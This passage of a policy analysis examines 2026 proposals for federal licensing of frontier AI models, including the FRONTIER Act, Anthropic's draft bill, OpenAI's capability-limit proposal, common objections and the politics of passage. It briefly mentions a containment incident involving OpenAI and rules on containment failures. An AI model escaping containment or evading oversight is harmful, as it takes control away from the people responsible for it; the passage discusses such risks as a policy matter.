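The summer's incidents changed what members asked for. In August, after OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led an appeal to House leaders (Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). In November, Trahan's revised bill no longer preempted stronger state laws.

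The new bill dropped preemption and lost Obernolte as a sponsor, although Trahan said they were still talking. Under the June draft, Republicans would have gotten the single national standard that Trump wanted, and Democrats would have gotten audits and reporting. By December, Democrats were asking for much more from the companies and offering less in return. They had some reason to wait, because New York's and Illinois's laws were about to take effect and their party was about to take control of Congress.

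### The draft that Anthropic circulated

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, without a license or federal standards. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits".

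The draft also made it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluators' findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

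Like the July FRONTIER Act, the draft would have displaced the three state frontier laws while leaving child-safety laws alone. It was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this probably made it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress.

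After the June export order and the Pentagon's supply chain label, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. Requiring officials to prove their case in court would protect a developer from an unfair order. But it would also shift the burden of proof from the developer, where a license puts it, to the government, so a model would stay on sale whenever the evidence was unclear. A court could instead check officials for bad faith without deciding every technical question from scratch.

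Hashim, whose publication Transformer generally favors stronger AI regulation, acknowledges that the draft improved on FRONTIER in its rules for companies' security and its handling of containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other problems.

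### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI had published its own plan for federal regulation by June. Under the plan, Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". Companies would have had one set of rules, close to those they already faced. OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI to evaluate frontier models.

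On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

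Like a license, this would put the burden of proof on the company, but it would rest on an agreement among the companies. Someone else would have to judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, and a company that had not agreed would face no limit. The SAFE draft would give CAISI a similar but binding power over the pace of development.

The proposal also needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing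 tasks. A developer could then make a model much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

Any licensing law would face the same problem in defining which models need a license. Counting computing operations, as the July FRONTIER Act did, leaves less room for dispute, but it doesn't measure danger either.

### The main objections to licensing

Critics have said since 2023 that licensing would protect the companies that already lead the industry. The usual reply is to exempt smaller firms, and the July FRONTIER Act put its heaviest duties on about five companies. Such an exemption would spare a start-up that builds products on someone else's model. It would do less for a well-funded challenger, which would face the full requirements just as it was catching up. Officials might also have based those requirements on its rivals' methods. Published tests and firm deadlines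 would help the challenger more than the leaders, who can withstand delays and already know the officials. Careful drafting could reduce the leaders' advantage but probably would not eliminate it.

Political abuse is a harder problem. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the export order against Anthropic. The department also exists partly to promote American business, so the regulator could face the same conflict that made the Atomic Energy Commission lenient. Supporters can answer that officials have already held back models without a licensing law, and that a statute could force them to publish their standards and defend their decisions in court. But every advanced model would need a license, so an official who wanted to punish a company would not have to wait for an emergency. How well the law protected developers would depend on how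 much its standard left to the regulator's judgment.

An American license also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. Supporters reply that the most capable models are American and their developers control access to them, so a license would apply where dangerous abilities are likely to appear first. But models with public weights trail closed ones by only a few months, so a six-month review could leave American defenders waiting for a tool while attackers downloaded something similar.

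Delaying a model's release for a license review would also delay defenders who use it to find and fix security flaws. OpenAI made this complaint about the limits on GPT-5.6. A license could let trusted organizations use a model during the review, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. This works well for a large bank or software company, but a county hospital, which may need the help more, is much less likely to get early access. That is a reason to keep reviews short even if early access is generous.

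The last common objection is that the government lacks the expertise. CAISI is small, and the July FRONTIER Act added little to it. The bill relied on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions created the post. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to set up the required rules and systems.

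One answer is to use private testers. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King favors the July bill's licensed verification organizations because they can adapt as the technology changes, whereas technical standards written into law would become outdated. The *Washington Examiner* article's reason for not simply giving CAISI more money is that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Private testers would have to invent them too, but several organizations could try different methods at once. Developers could choose lenient testers, as Bullock feared under Anthropic's draft, and licensing the testers helps only if someone in government knows enough to recognize a bad one.

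The SAFE draft calls for hiring government evaluators, who would have to come from a small group of people whom AI companies also want to employ. This makes its 18-month delay look more reasonable, because with a shorter delay the rules would start before the government had many people to apply them.

### Voters and campaign money

Polls suggest that the public wants stricter rules. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast, and a poll for Transformer in December found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

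These results show support for caution in general, which is a weaker position than support for a license. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular for other reasons, and did not describe a particular law. People may also favor a rule without changing their vote over it. Still, politicians in both parties saw an opportunity. Hashim and colleagues describe articles by Trahan, who said Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters wanted, and by Republican Nathaniel Moran, who said his party should offer safeguards that still let the country move fast.

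AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the midterms. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light national rules over state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman, who later co-wrote the proposal for capability limits. The committee's main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

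The industry therefore funded both sides of the argument. A member of Congress who supported licensing could expect attacks from one well-funded group but might get help from another. Transformer's Veronica Irwin expects far more AI money in the 2028 election than in the midterms.

### What a licensing bill needs in order to pass

These bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a month left. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress.

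Licensing bills should get a hearing more easily in the new Congress. Democrats won the midterms and take control in January, which lets them choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come up for a vote. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and its likely next chair, published six principles for AI legislation in October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says these principles should guide action on catastrophic risks. If House Democrats agreed on a licensing bill, they could pass it in the House without Republican votes.

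In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, far more than Democrats will have. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but Senate rules generally limit them to taxes and spending, so a licensing system would not qualify. Sponsors would need support from a sizable group of Republican senators. In early December, their only Republican supporter in Congress was a House member.

The obvious concession for sponsors to offer is a bill that pairs a strong federal license with preemption of state laws on frontier models, while leaving child-safety laws in place. This might attract Republicans who want a single national standard, and it is probably the most likely way to win Trump's support. Many Democrats and safety groups would accept it only if the federal rules were clearly stronger than the state laws they replaced. It could also lose some Republicans, since Roy rejects preemption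 and Maloy wants Utah to be free to set its own safeguards. Sponsors could instead leave state laws alone, as the December bills do, and look for more Republicans who think like Maloy. That would keep the bill's current supporters but give the technology industry little reason to stop fighting it.

Trump could still veto a licensing bill that passes Congress. His administration has itself held back models, so he may not object to the basic idea, but a statute would limit how officials use that power. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which would require many Republicans to oppose him.

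Sponsors could try to attach a license to the must-pass defense bill. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 bill, which he had rejected partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. But the leaders who negotiate the defense bill usually remove anything that might stop it from passing, as they did with preemption in 2025. The fiscal 2027 bill was already in its final stages when the new proposals appeared, so the next good opportunity is the fiscal 2028 bill, which would probably pass in December 2027. If the SAFE AI Act became law as part of that bill with its 18-month delay intact, most of its rules would take effect in June 2029, five months after Trump leaves office.
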